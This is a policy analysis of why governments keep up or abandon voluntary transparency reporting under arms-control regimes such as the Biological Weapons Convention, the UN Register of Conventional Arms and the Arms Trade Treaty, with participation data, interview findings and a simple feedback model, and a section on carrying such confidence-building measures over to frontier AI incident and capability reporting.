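# What Sustains Voluntary Transparency Reporting in International AI Safety Regimes

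## How voluntary reporting between governments works

In a voluntary reporting regime, governments agree to send one another reports about themselves, on a schedule or after certain events, and face no legal penalty if they send nothing. The reports often cover subjects that governments guard closely, such as weapons, military budgets, troop exercises and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The United Nations set up a report on military spending in 1981 and a register of conventional arms in 1991. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, have exchanged yearly reports on their laboratories since 1987, and in 1991 they agreed to add their biological defence programmes. Since nobody can compel a report, such a regime depends on its members staying willing to write them.

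Diplomats call these exchanges confidence-building measures (CBMs), which are meant to reduce suspicion between states, usually without limiting what they may possess. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Puscas's study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, traces the term to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to voluntarily exchange information about major military activities, announce them and let others observe them. The United States and the Soviet Union had already opened a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1972 to notify each other of naval exercises.

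### Why rivals tell each other anything

Secrecy is risky even for a government with nothing to hide. A laboratory that grows anthrax to test a vaccine looks, from the outside, much like one that grows it for a weapon, and a rival government that cannot tell them apart has reason to plan for the weapon. The rival may then start its own weapons programme, which alarms the first government. A page of facts about who runs the laboratory, who pays for it and which organisms it keeps can interrupt this escalation if the rival believes it. Outbreaks of disease raise the same problem. When anthrax killed people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, Moscow blamed tainted meat, while other governments correctly suspected a weapons facility. The dispute was still unresolved at the first review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention a year later.

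Governments also report to show that they keep their promises. Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 diplomats and independent experts about reports under the Biological Weapons Convention for *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024). Several valued the pages on national laws and regulations because a state can use them to show that it takes the ban seriously.

The government that writes the report also benefits. Delegations told Shearer and colleagues that they learned from gathering the data what biological research their own country was doing and who was in charge of it. Poorer countries also used the exchange to find partners and technical help. Richard Guthrie, who has long covered the Convention's meetings, writes in CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) that compiling a report brings together ministries that share responsibility for the subject but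 rarely talk about it.

The interviewees largely agreed that a government with a secret weapons programme would leave it out of its reports. They thought states were unlikely to report anything incriminating, or anything that others could not already find by other means. The reports can therefore help an innocent government that its rivals might misread, and they do little to expose a guilty one. This is less than the word "transparency" suggests, but it is still useful because mistaken suspicion can also start an arms race.

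### Declarations and notifications

Puscas sorts confidence-building measures into steps for states to take and actions for them to avoid. The steps are transparency measures, such as exchanging information or inviting visitors, and cooperation measures, such as naming contact points, holding consultations or training other countries' officials. The actions to avoid are set out in constraints, such as the Vienna Document of 1999's limit on how often European states may hold exercises with more than 40,000 troops.

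Reports are transparency measures and take two forms. A declaration is a periodic account, usually yearly, of a state's own activities or holdings. A notification is a prompt message about something that has happened or is about to happen, such as a missile launch, a large military exercise or a satellite falling out of orbit. A declaration requires staff to compile it patiently, whereas a notification requires someone on duty with the authority to send it and someone in the receiving government available to answer.

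Annual declarations work badly for reporting individual events. The Biological Weapons Convention has a form for unusual outbreaks of disease, but states submit it with a yearly return that covers the previous calendar year. An outbreak in January 2025 therefore belonged in the return due on 15 April 2026, fifteen months later. Experts told Shearer and colleagues that online outbreak reports now reach everyone long before that.

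### The Biological Weapons Convention exchanges

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, entered into force in 1975 and was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons. It has no inspection system and, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, no organisation to implement it. According to a September 2025 background paper by the treaty's Implementation Support Unit, the 189 members rely on that unit, which has four staff in the UN's Geneva office, for administrative support.

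Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began exchanging information as a partial substitute for verification. At the Second Review Conference, in September 1986, they agreed by consensus to share data every year "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" and to improve cooperation in peaceful biology. Experts worked out the reporting forms in 1987, and the 1991 review conference expanded them. Since the last revision, in 2011, there have been six forms, lettered A to G without D. They cover laboratories and biological defence programmes, outbreaks, publication policy, legislation, past weapons and defence programmes, and vaccine factories.

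Members of the Biological Weapons Convention still disagree about what they promised. The 1986 text has them "to implement" the measures "on the basis of mutual co-operation", and diplomats described the result as politically binding, meaning a commitment between governments that is not enforceable as treaty law. A state that breaks such a commitment has gone back on its word but has not violated the treaty, and the main consequence is reproach. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) tells national officials that participation is a requirement. Shearer and colleagues found substantial support for that view among the people they interviewed, and as much for the view that the returns are wholly voluntary. The reproach has been mild, as fewer than half the members sent a return in any year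 before 2021.

Reporting differs from verification, which means checking a declaration against independent evidence, for instance by sending inspectors to the laboratory. Guthrie notes that some analysts place confidence-building and verification on one continuum and others treat them as distinct, but that most agree the Convention's returns hold too little detail to judge whether a state is complying. The Soviet case shows why the difference matters. In February 1991, more than four years after the members had agreed to exchange data, the US government told Congress in a report quoted by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson that Moscow had kept up an offensive programme since the 1930s and was still violating the treaty.

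Governments have discussed stronger measures, including legally binding ones, in a working group since 2023. The group's ninth session closed on 21 August 2026 with a brief procedural report, and the support unit was still circulating new drafts of the main report a week later, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

### One return, from January to its readers

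Each member is supposed to name a national contact point to coordinate its return, and UNODA suggests naming a post instead of a person where staff change often. In January the contact point meets officials from the health, agriculture, defence and other ministries, and writes to each ministry for its information. It sends reminders in early February. Provincial governments, universities, trade associations and firms also hold some of the information. Form A, for instance, has fields for the name, owner, address, funders, organisms and floor area of every laboratory built to the highest containment standard. Australia's return, which UNODA reprints as a model, lists four such laboratories. The British model for Form G lists flu vaccine plants in Liverpool belonging to MedImmune and Novartis.

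Officials compiling a return may not know which programmes to include or whom to ask. In a small country, the same few people also write the reports due under other agreements on weapons and disease. Interviewees told Shearer and colleagues that the first return takes far more effort than any later one.

By the middle of March, the office should have a full draft to review. Officials look for gaps and contradictions and decide what they are willing to disclose. UNODA's template letter to ministries and firms includes an optional warning that the government may publish the return, with a request to flag anything that should not be made public. Officials can deliberately leave a sensitive laboratory out at this stage. But a laboratory can also be missing because two agencies each thought the other would list it, or because they understood "biological defence" differently. Puscas stresses that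 states may submit wrong information through haste or poor coordination, without intending to break the treaty. Other governments reading the return cannot tell whether an omission was deliberate.

The contact point then sends the return to the support unit through an online portal, by e-mail or on paper. A cover sheet has boxes for "nothing to declare" and "nothing new to declare", the second with a space for the year of the last real entry. UNODA asks officials to write the relevant phrase on the form itself and never leave it blank, because a nil report distinguishes "nothing happened" from "no answer". However, a government can tick the second box for years without checking for changes. Members may send incomplete returns and add to them afterwards, and UNODA says in *How to submit* (2024) that a late return is much better than none.

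The support unit then circulates the returns it has received. All member states can read every return since 1987, while UNODA's *Confidence Building Measures* explains that each government chooses whether the public may read its own. Most governments keep theirs restricted. Language is another obstacle, since a state may write its return in any of the six official UN languages and the unit does not translate it. One interviewee told Shearer and colleagues of an estimate that manual translation would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half the Convention's annual budget. The portal has offered automatic translation since 2024, but only for public returns.

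Finally, governments have to read the returns themselves, because the unit counts them but has no mandate to analyse them. Even rich governments tend to read only those from neighbours, countries with similar programmes and countries they already suspect. A government that finds something odd can ask the state concerned, because Article V of the treaty obliges members to consult one another over problems. Few do, and a question can feel like an accusation. A return may therefore be handled correctly at every earlier stage and still reassure no one. The following January, the contact point starts the next return by correcting the old one.

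### Carrying the practice over to AI

Proposals to apply this practice to artificial intelligence often use three terms. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the set changes with each generation. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, though some definitions, including some in law, also cover near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. A capability report describes what a model can do in dangerous domains, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and is usually based on tests. Incident reports resemble notifications, and the United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a channel for AI incidents. Capability reports are closer to declarations, though a company is more likely to issue one with each new model than once a year.

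An early attempt to apply the idea to AI came from a 2023 workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the workshop's proceedings, appeared that August. The measures it listed included crisis hotlines, incident sharing, joint exercises, shared tests, labels for AI-generated content, and system cards, the documents in which a developer sets out a model's intended uses, limits and test results. OpenAI had already published a system card for its GPT-4 model that March. The participants did not settle which model behaviours would count as incidents, why anyone would join an incident-sharing agreement, or how members could ensure accurate reports while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy.

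The Biological Weapons Convention lets a member ask the UN Security Council to investigate a suspected breach. The proceedings also list the Convention among treaties with third-party verification, which is a mistake or, at best, a generous description of that right. Anyone who takes the Convention as a model for AI should expect reporting without inspection.

Governments have since shown interest, within limits. In May 2024 UNIDIR asked a group of states to rate the political acceptability of possible AI measures from 1 to 4. A public commitment to write a national AI strategy scored 3.7, and a new UN expert group on confidence-building scored lowest, at 2.5. Puscas cautions that a larger group might have answered differently, and suggests that the low scores for new bodies may reflect worry about duplicated work and the limited capacity of smaller delegations.

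The main difference from arms control is who holds the information. Biological returns also cover private firms, but a health ministry can list a country's vaccine plants because it licenses them. The company that trains and tests a frontier model is the first, and often the only, party to know what the model can do. A government that wanted to declare its country's AI capabilities to a rival would have to get most of the facts from a few competing companies, and would often be unable to check them. Shoker and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most developers were not governments, that outsiders had trouble confirming the results in a system card, and that adversaries might have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models could do.

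## The participation record in arms control

Voluntary AI reporting depends on members sending their reports, and arms control offers nearly forty years of evidence on how often governments do. Most of it comes from four regimes: the yearly reports under the Biological Weapons Convention, the UN Register of Conventional Arms, the UN Report on Military Expenditures, and the reports under the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), a 2013 agreement that regulates the international trade in weapons. Only the ATT places a clear legal duty on its members to report every year, so comparing it with the other three gives some idea of how much a legal duty affects reporting.

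### How to count

The usual measure is the participation rate, the share of members that submitted a report for a given year. It depends heavily on who counts as a member. The Register asks all 193 UN members for a report, including many that take no interest in it, while under the Arms Trade Treaty only the governments that chose to join are expected to report. The rate can also fall while the number of reports rises every year, if new members join faster than they start reporting.

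The rate does not show whether the same governments report each year. The BWC Implementation Support Unit counts a state as a regular reporter if it has sent a return in at least three of the past five years. In September 2025 the unit found that, of the Convention's 19 members in the Middle East, 17 had sent at least one return since 1987, 13 were regular reporters, and 12 had sent a return so far that year. The region's participation was therefore 89%, 68% or 63%, depending on the measure.

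Two further measures are completeness and publicity. Completeness is how much of the requested information a report contains. A Register return that lists imports but omits the size of the country's tank fleet counts the same toward the total as one that gives both. Publicity is how many of the reports outsiders can read. Every Register report is public, but members of the Biological Weapons Convention and the Arms Trade Treaty may share theirs only with other members.

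Any total also depends on the day of the count, because late reports keep arriving. Governments were due to report their 2021 arms transfers to the Register in 2022. A UN report that summer put the number of returns at 37. UNIDIR's *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022) gave 40 at the end of August, which would have been the lowest total in the Register's history. A month later, *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, 2022) found 41 in the online database. *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures* (Wezeman and Wezeman), a chapter on 2023 in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gave 56, and UNODA's yearbook for 2023 gave 62. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), a presentation by the ATT's secretariat,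 listed 65 in August 2026. Some of the extra reports were late, and others were treaty reports that UNODA added to the Register. UNIDIR's alarm was reasonable in 2022, but the total for 2021 no longer looks like the lowest on record.

### Biological Weapons Convention returns

Fewer than half the members of the Biological Weapons Convention sent a return in any year before 2021. CBW Events describes a minor peak in 2016, when a review conference drew attention to the subject, followed by a small dip in 2017 and a rise since then. Members sent 106 returns in 2023, the first time the total passed 100, and a record 113 in 2024, when 60% of the Convention's 187 members took part.

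The support unit had received returns from 101 of the 189 members by 11 August 2025 and from 108 by 12 September. Seven governments thus reported between those dates, about four months after the 15 April deadline. The unit expected the final total to exceed the record. Its paper describes the 113 returns as covering activities in 2024, but they must be the returns that governments sent in 2024 about 2023, since the paper gives the 2025 returns separately.

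Governments had made public only 31 of the 104 returns for 2023 (30%), and those 31 governments are about one in six of the Convention's members. (CBW Events counts 106 returns, probably because some arrived late.) UNODA's *CBM Report Submissions* page names every state that has reported, so anyone can check whether a government sent a return, but usually not what was in it.

It is harder to tell whether the returns have become more complete as their number has grown. Japan has promoted a step-by-step approach in which a state first sends only the forms it has information for, and CBW Events notes that making the forms easier may also make them less useful. Some of the growth may therefore come from partial returns.

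### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

The Register asks governments to report their imports and exports of seven kinds of heavy weapon, from battle tanks to missiles, in the previous calendar year. More than 90 states reported in most years of the 1990s and more than 110 in the early 2000s. Holtom and colleagues put the peak at 124 reports, for 2001, while Inter Press Service's *U.N. Prepares for Overhaul of Arms Trade Reporting* (2014) gives 126. By 2012 the number had fallen to 72. Wezeman and Wezeman, in their SIPRI chapter on 2021, found no year from 2014 onwards with more than 48 reports, a quarter of UN members. They counted 39 for 2020, and late returns raised that to 41, still the lowest on record.

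Most of the governments that stopped reporting had nothing to report. According to Holtom and colleagues, an average of 59% of submissions in 2000–2003 were nil reports, from states that had neither imported nor exported any heavy weapons that year. For 2020 the share was 10%. Assuming 120 reports a year in the early 2000s and 40 for 2020, nil reports fell from about 70 to 4, while reports with any content fell from about 50 to 36. The Register lost much less information about the arms trade than the drop in total reports suggests. However, silence from a small country no longer gave assurance that it had imported nothing. Reporting from Latin America and the Caribbean fell sharply, and Holtom and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no African state had reported for several years.

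In December 2022 the UN General Assembly expressed "concern at the low number of reports", though the number was already rising by then. Wezeman and Wezeman counted 70 reports in 2023, with ten of the additional reporters in the Americas. UNODA's yearbook gives 69 for 2024, or 36% of UN members, including eight from Africa, but gives 65 in another passage. According to Nijs, the UN's database and website together held 72 reports on 2025 transfers by 23 August 2026. That figure is comparable with UNIDIR's count of 40 at the end of August 2022, because both were taken about three months after the deadline. Reporting to the Register has recovered a little over a third of its decline between the peak and 2022.

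Some of that recovery comes from the Arms Trade Treaty. Since 2022, members of the treaty have been able to tick a box that lets its secretariat pass their treaty report to UNODA, which enters it in the Register. UNODA credits this arrangement with part of the increase. For 2025, 41 of the 70 governments that had sent a treaty report agreed to share it, up from 31 of 80 for 2021. But many of them would have reported to the Register anyway. Holtom and colleagues found that 11 of the first 18 governments to agree were already in the Register's figures, so the arrangement had added seven. If the same proportion held for the 41, which is a rough assumption from one small sample, the treaty would account for about 16 of the 72 reports, or half of the rise since 2022. Some of the other half may also have been prompted, since UNODA has run special efforts to encourage reporting.

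Reports to the Register have become more numerous but less detailed. The Register also invites states to list the heavy weapons they hold and those they buy from their own factories. For 2020, 19 of 39 reports included holdings and eight included domestic purchases. For 2022 the figures were 12 and four out of 70, and for 2023 they were 15 and five out of 69. A likely reason is that the treaty asks only about imports and exports, so a government that forwards its treaty report leaves out the size of its arsenal, which a worried neighbour would most like to know.

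Even the figures on transfers have gaps. The US report for 2022 listed 44 combat aircraft delivered to seven countries, but Wezeman and Wezeman found public evidence of at least 17 more, 12 of them for Qatar. Russia's report for 2020 omitted an estimated 19 combat aircraft for Algeria, Egypt and Syria, and none of the three governments reported to the Register that year. A seller's omission shows up in the Register only if the buyer reports too.

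The Register's record looks better when measured by weapons rather than by governments. UNODA estimates that it captures about 90% of the volume of the world's arms trade. Large exporters have mostly kept reporting, often because their national laws require it, and half of the 20 largest have reported in at least 27 of the Register's first 30 years. Large importers have a much worse record. Seven of the ten largest did not report for 2020, and four (Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt and Pakistan) did not report for 2022. Saudi Arabia has never reported to the Register, and Egypt has done so only once, for 1992. Saudi Arabia and Qatar do report regularly under the Biological Weapons Convention, where they are allowed to keep their returns from the public, so a general culture of secrecy does not fully explain why they fail to report to the Register.

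### The UN Report on Military Expenditures

The military spending report has never been popular, and participation peaked at 81 states, for 2001. Between 30 and 46 states reported for each year from 2017 to 2021, including late reports. Wezeman and Wezeman counted 62 reports for 2022, with 36 from Europe, 12 from the Americas, ten from Asia and Oceania, three from the Middle East and one from Africa. In 2024, UNODA received reports from 57 states, or 30% of UN members, and none were African.

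The states that report also change from year to year. Ten states that had not taken part in 2020 did so in 2021, and nine that had taken part in 2020 did not return. The total can therefore stay almost the same even when many of the participants change. Wezeman and Wezeman suggest staff changes, poor institutional memory and lack of money as possible reasons for the turnover.

The report also covers much less of its subject than the Register does. The 43 states that had reported for 2020 by the end of 2021 accounted for a quarter of world military spending, because the United States, China and several other large spenders had not reported. Few of the missing governments were keeping their total spending secret, since 152 of the 168 states whose spending SIPRI tried to estimate for 2020 had published their military budgets in official documents at home. This may be one reason why a government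 sees little point in sending the same numbers to the UN.

The reports also vary in completeness. Of the 57 reports in 2024, 23 used the standardised form and 26 used a simplified one. Both forms break spending down by branch of the armed forces and by function. Four governments gave only a single total, and four sent nil reports because they spend nothing on armed forces.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

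Article 13 of the Arms Trade Treaty requires each member to report its arms exports and imports by 31 May of the following year. Nijs gives figures for each year since the first reports, up to August 2026.

| Year covered | Reports due | Received by Aug. 2026 | Share received | Share at first count | Share of reports kept private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 61 | 53 | 87% | 72% | 8% |
| 2016 | 75 | 59 | 79% | 63% | 12% |
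| 2017 | 89 | 67 | 75% | 54% | 15% |
| 2018 | 92 | 72 | 78% | 60% | 22% |
| 2019 | 97 | 75 | 77% | – | 29% |
| 2020 | 105 | 79 | 75% | 54% | 35% |
| 2021 | 110 | 80 | 73% | 57% | 34% |
| 2022 | 110 | 80 | 73% | 58% | 33% |
| 2023 | 112 | 81 | 72% | 57% | 30% |
| 2024 | 113 | 78 | 69% | 64% | 31% |
| 2025 | 115 | 70 | 61% | 61% | 30% |

The column for the share received appears to show a steady slide from 87% to 61%, but that is misleading. Governments have had more than ten years to send their reports for 2015 and only a few months to send those for 2025. The rate for any single year climbs with time. For 2023, the ATT Secretariat had 64 of 112 reports at the members' conference in August 2024 and 77 a year later, and it has 81 now. The first count, which the secretariat presents at each year's conference, compares like with like. By that measure participation dropped between 2015 and 2017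 and has since moved between 54% and 64%. (Nijs gives no first count for 2019. The figure of 54% from Stohl and Bramlett (2025), in *Ten Years of ATT Reporting*, a study for the Stimson Center in Washington, fits the same range.)

New members explain much of the early drop in the Arms Trade Treaty's (ATT) reporting rate. Of the 61 states that owed a report for 2015, 83% had reported for 2024 by March 2026, according to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026). The rate for all members was then 68%, which implies that only about half of the states that joined later had reported. Reporting among the original 61 has fallen slightly, and many governments joined without a system for recording arms transfers.

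Stohl and Bramlett measured how regularly members reported by checking each one's whole record. In October 2025, 67 of the 113 states that owed reports had sent every one, 23 had sent some and 23 had never sent any. Twelve of the states that had never reported were in Africa and six in the Americas. Of the 41 governments whose reports for 2024 were still missing, 26 were on the UN's lists of least developed countries or small island states. France, one of the world's largest arms exporters, was also late, as were Austria and Hungary. The Bahamas and Guyana sent their first reports that year, although they had owed reports since 2016.

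Each year, between 35% and 50% of the reports due from governments have arrived by the deadline. The figure was 41% in 2026, although the secretariat already allows an extra week.

Governments have also become less willing to let the public read their arms trade reports. Members kept 8% of the reports for 2015 private and 35% of those for 2020, and the share has stayed at around 30% since. Although the treaty has gained members, the number of reports the public can read has barely changed. It was about 49 for 2015, when 61 were due, and about the same for 2025, when 115 were due.

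### What a legal duty adds

By late August 2026, 61% of the states required to report under the Arms Trade Treaty had done so, while 37% of UN members had reported to the voluntary UN Register of Conventional Arms. The legal obligation may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups differ. Governments that ratify a treaty on the arms trade have already shown some interest in openness, whereas the Register's figure covers all 193 UN members, including those that ignore it.

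Comparing the same governments under both regimes is more informative. In their chapter on 2021, Wezeman and Wezeman found that 60 of the treaty's 110 members had reported for 2020 and that 52 of these had made their reports public. The treaty and the Register use similar forms and the same definitions of major weapons, so each of the 52 could have sent its data to the Register with little extra work, but only 34 did. Italy, for example, reported only to the treaty. At most five governments did the reverse, because the other 34 of the Register's 39 reports came from the 52. Two of the five were Russia and India, which do not belong to the treaty.

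This is decent evidence that the treaty elicits reports that a request alone does not, but the legal duty may not be the reason. The treaty also has its own secretariat, which publishes the names of states that have not reported, and a yearly conference that discusses the reporting rate. It also covers small arms, such as rifles and pistols, as a full category. Holtom and colleagues point out that nearly every state trades in small arms and that many worry about illegal trafficking in them, so the treaty may matter more to governments that don't buy tanks. The treaty has no penalty for failing to report, which makes it harder to credit the legal duty alone.

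The biological returns further weaken the case that a legal duty increases reporting. Stohl and Bramlett counted reports from 64% of the treaty's members four months after the 2025 deadline. In the same year, five months after its own deadline, the Biological Weapons Convention had returns from 57% of a much larger membership, many of whom consider them voluntary. A difference of seven percentage points is small for a legal duty, although the Convention took more than thirty years to reach that level and the treaty reached a similar one at once.

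In the Americas, a treaty on transparency in weapons purchases requires its members to report their arms transfers each year. Wezeman and Wezeman found a public record of only one state, Chile, having done so from 2015 to 2021. The Vienna Document is only politically binding, but under it European and North American governments exchange data on their forces and major weapons every year through the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). In 2023, 51 of the 57 participating states did so. The exchange is confidential, and its members have faced one another across the same borders for decades.

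A legal duty therefore seems to help modestly with governments that are already half willing. It cannot keep a regime going once the members lose interest, and it does not guarantee openness. UNIDIR noted in 2022 that 63 governments had reported under the treaty for 2021 but 22 had kept their reports private. That left 41 public reports, almost the same as the Register's 40. For 2025 the Register is well ahead, with 72 public reports against about 49 under the treaty.

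### Which regimes declined and which recovered

| Regime | Duty to report | High point | Low point | Latest count | Open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention returns | Disputed; at most politically binding | 113 of 187 members, in 2024 | Under half of members every year before 2021 | 108 of 189 by 12 Sept. 2025 | 30% of returns for 2023 |
| UN Register of Conventional Arms | Voluntary | 124 reports, for 2001 | 39 to 41, for 2020 | 72 of 193, for 2025 | All |
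| UN Report on Military Expenditures | Voluntary | 81 reports, for 2001 | 30, in the weakest year from 2017 to 2021 | 57 of 193, in 2024 | All |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Legal | 72% at first count, for 2015 | 54% at first count, for 2017 and 2020 | 70 of 115 (61%), for 2025 | 70% of reports for 2025 |

Of the four, only the Biological Weapons Convention has clearly grown in participation, and it had no earlier peak to fall from. Participation in the Register collapsed and has partly recovered, with help from the Arms Trade Treaty. Participation in the military spending report also recovered from its low, but it slipped back in 2024 and remains patchy. Participation in the Arms Trade Treaty fell in its first years and has been roughly level since, and newer members participate less than the founders.

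Reports to the OSCE's exchange on arms transfers, which is separate from the Vienna Document, fell from 45 for 2020 to 40 for 2021 and 36 for 2022, while the UN's figures were rising. Reporting can evidently decline even in the region with the strongest habit of it. Wezeman and Wezeman found that around three-fifths of all states took part in none of the UN or OSCE schemes in 2023.

### The largest powers

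The United States, China and Russia have all reported to the Register in most years, but each has recently missed at least one. The United States and China both failed to report in 2021, after a decade in which neither had missed a year, and neither publicly explained why. The United States also failed to report in 2022, which an official attributed to staffing problems. In 2023 it sent its overdue report for 2021 with its on-time report for 2022. China had resumed reporting by then, but Russia had not. Russia's failure to report for 2022 was only its second, after 2011, and it followed the invasion of Ukraine. In October 2025, Russia's delegate still called the Register one of the key mechanisms for transparency, while objecting to attempts to widen its scope, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting* (2025).

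The United States, China and Russia have not reliably reported their military spending. According to Wezeman and Wezeman, as of the end of 2023 the United States had sent no report since the one for 2015, China none since 2021 and Russia none since 2020. China has sent every report it owed under the Arms Trade Treaty, while the United States signed the treaty without ratifying it and Russia never signed. According to the ATT Secretariat, 33 of the 50 largest arms exporters now belong to the treaty, and 11 more have signed but not ratified it.

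The large powers often report little detail. China and Russia give the Register only the number of items in each category, as they have for 30 years. For 2021, Russia reported delivering 12 combat aircraft to Vietnam without naming the type, while Belarus specified that the four jets it had sent to Serbia were MiG-29s. Vietnam's neighbours could not tell from Russia's report what the 12 aircraft could do.

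## Why governments stop reporting or never start

Governments seldom explain why a report is missing, and in most regimes nobody asks them to. Most of what outsiders know about the reasons comes from interviews with officials. The rest comes from patterns in which governments report and from a few disputes in which a government announced that it was leaving.

### The Johns Hopkins interviews

The fullest interview study is by Shearer and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who held interviews about Biological Weapons Convention returns from May 2023 to January 2024. They invited more than 160 people and offices in 87 countries and interviewed 53 people from 24 countries in 37 interviews. Of these, 23 were with 38 people who worked on or with national delegations, and 14 were with 15 independent experts. The study's *Interview Guide* has 14 questions, including how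 much effort a return takes and whether any return had ever revealed a worrying activity. Interviewees could steer the conversation to what mattered to them, and the researchers promised not to attribute their remarks.

Four team members then labelled passages in the transcripts and notes, using 73 codes in five groups: the subject under discussion, the value the speaker saw in it, who was responsible, the speaker's attitude, and what made a change feasible or not. They applied these codes 4,419 times. To choose the themes for their article, they kept every code that came up in at least ten interviews. They also kept codes that delegations raised much more often than independent experts, or the reverse, after adjusting for the larger number of delegation interviews. They then added topics that they had judged important in advance or that struck them during the interviews. Because 61 of the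 73 codes came up in at least ten interviews, the counting excluded few codes, and much of the selection still depended on the researchers' judgement.

Two obstacles to participation stood out. Members disagree about whether they must report, and many doubt that reporting is worth the effort.

The sample limits what these answers can show. Of the 23 delegation interviews Shearer and colleagues conducted, 17 were with states that report regularly, one with an irregular reporter, three with states that had sent their first return in 2022 or later, and only two with states that had rarely or never reported. Most of the officials were therefore explaining why other governments don't report. About half of the invitations to delegations went unanswered, and 11 states declined, so the study probably missed many of the governments it most needed to hear from. The researchers add that officials may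 have been guarded with an American organisation, and that everyone had to answer in English. They use words such as "several" and "numerous" only to describe the interviews. The study is good evidence that certain obstacles exist, but it doesn't estimate how many governments each one stops.

### Too much work for too few people

Interviewees described the first return as far more work than later ones, and Shearer and colleagues checked whether reporting records reflect this. Of 128 states that had sent a first return by 2020, 88 reported in at least half of the years that followed. Excluding early adopters, 54 of 90 did. The researchers took this as support for the view that the first return is the main hurdle, but governments that find reporting easy, or care about the subject, may be likelier both to start and to continue. Either way, 40 of the 128 states reported in fewer than half of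 the years after their first return.

Staff shortages make every return harder to complete. The official who compiles the biological return may also have to report on Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of terrorists' hands. The same official may have to complete a yearly self-assessment of the country's outbreak readiness for the World Health Organization and prepare for a visit by outside evaluators on the same subject. Interviewees called the overlap a double-edged sword. A ministry could collect the data once and use them several times, but only if someone there knows all the forms well enough to see where they overlap, and a small ministry is the least likely to have such a person.

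A shortage of staff can also reflect a choice. The United States attributed its missing arms report in 2022 to staffing, but it could presumably have assigned someone to the task if the report had been a higher priority.

### Doubtful duties and unread returns

Officials' willingness to prioritize a return depends partly on whether they think their government owes it. Some interviewees who considered the biological returns obligatory argued on legal grounds that the review conferences adopted them by consensus, as they do decisions on members' annual dues and meeting dates, so the returns should have the same standing. An overworked official who considers the returns voluntary has a good reason to do other reports first.

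Some interviewees thought a legal duty would lead to more reports, which fits the modest advantage the Arms Trade Treaty seems to have. But several would accept such a duty only as part of a wider agreement that included verification. Members have failed to reach that agreement for decades and may never do so, which holds up the legal duty too.

Officials also find it hard to justify the work when hardly anyone reads the returns. The interview guide included a question about whether returns had ever exposed a concerning activity or resolved a doubt, but the published article contains no example of either. Diplomats may know of examples they would not share, but officials still have little evidence to cite when arguing for the staff time.

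The interviewees described a loop in which governments think poorly of the exchange because few states report and nobody analyses the results. Governments therefore put little effort into reporting, so fewer returns arrive and the exchange becomes even less useful. Shearer and colleagues suggest that the loop can also run the other way, with more use of the returns attracting more of them.

### A model of the loop

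A small model makes the loop easier to examine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, which nobody has estimated for a real regime.

Each year, every government compares the benefit of reporting with the cost. Part of the benefit, *a*, is the same whatever others do, such as learning what the country's own laboratories are working on. The rest is *v* × *s*, where *s* is the share of members that reported last year and *v* measures how much their reporting matters. Costs differ between governments and range evenly from 0, for one with all the data at hand, to *k*, for the one that finds the job hardest. A government reports if *a* + *v* × *s* exceeds its own cost. Because costs range evenly, the share of governments with a cost below any given amount is that amount divided by *k*. Therefore:

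next year's share = (*a* + *v* × *s*) / *k*, up to a maximum of 1

If *a* = 0.1, *v* = 0.6 and *k* = 1, and a quarter of the members reported last year, the benefit of reporting is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25. A quarter of governments have costs below 0.25, so a quarter report again and participation stays at that level. In general, participation settles at *a* / (*k* − *v*), or at 100% if that is 1 or more. The table shows what happens when the highest cost falls and nothing else changes.

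| Highest cost (*k*) | Share that would report if others' reports did not matter | Share at which participation settles | Share after five years, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 12.5% | 50% | 44% |
| 0.7 | 14% | 100% | 65% |

Cutting the highest cost from 1 to 0.8 raises participation in the first year from 25% to only 31%. But those extra reports make reporting more worthwhile for everyone, so more governments join each year until half of them report. A further cut half that size, to 0.7, eventually brings in the rest. The closer the highest cost gets to *v*, the more this feedback increases the effect of each cut.

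By the same arithmetic, if a regime with full participation lengthened its form enough to raise *k* from 0.7 to 0.8, it would eventually lose half its reporters. The interviewees, who had no such model, warned repeatedly that even a useful addition to the biological forms could reduce participation if it took more work.

The model also gives some reason to doubt that low participation is a trap. Suppose *k* is 1 and a one-off campaign doubles participation from 25% to 50%. Participation then falls to 40%, 34% and 30% over the next three years, on its way back to 25%. The effect of a bad year would fade in the same way. For a regime to get stuck at either a low or a high level, many governments would need to have similar costs, so that hardly any change what they do until participation crosses a threshold, and then most change together. The slow rise in biological returns since 2017 looks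 more like gradual adjustment than a threshold, though a single rising series is not enough to be sure.

Some of the model's simplifications could change its results. It assumes that reporting takes a government the same amount of work every year, although the first report takes the most, and it counts a partial report as a full one. It also gives every member's reports equal weight, although a government cares far more about its neighbours' reports than about those of distant countries.

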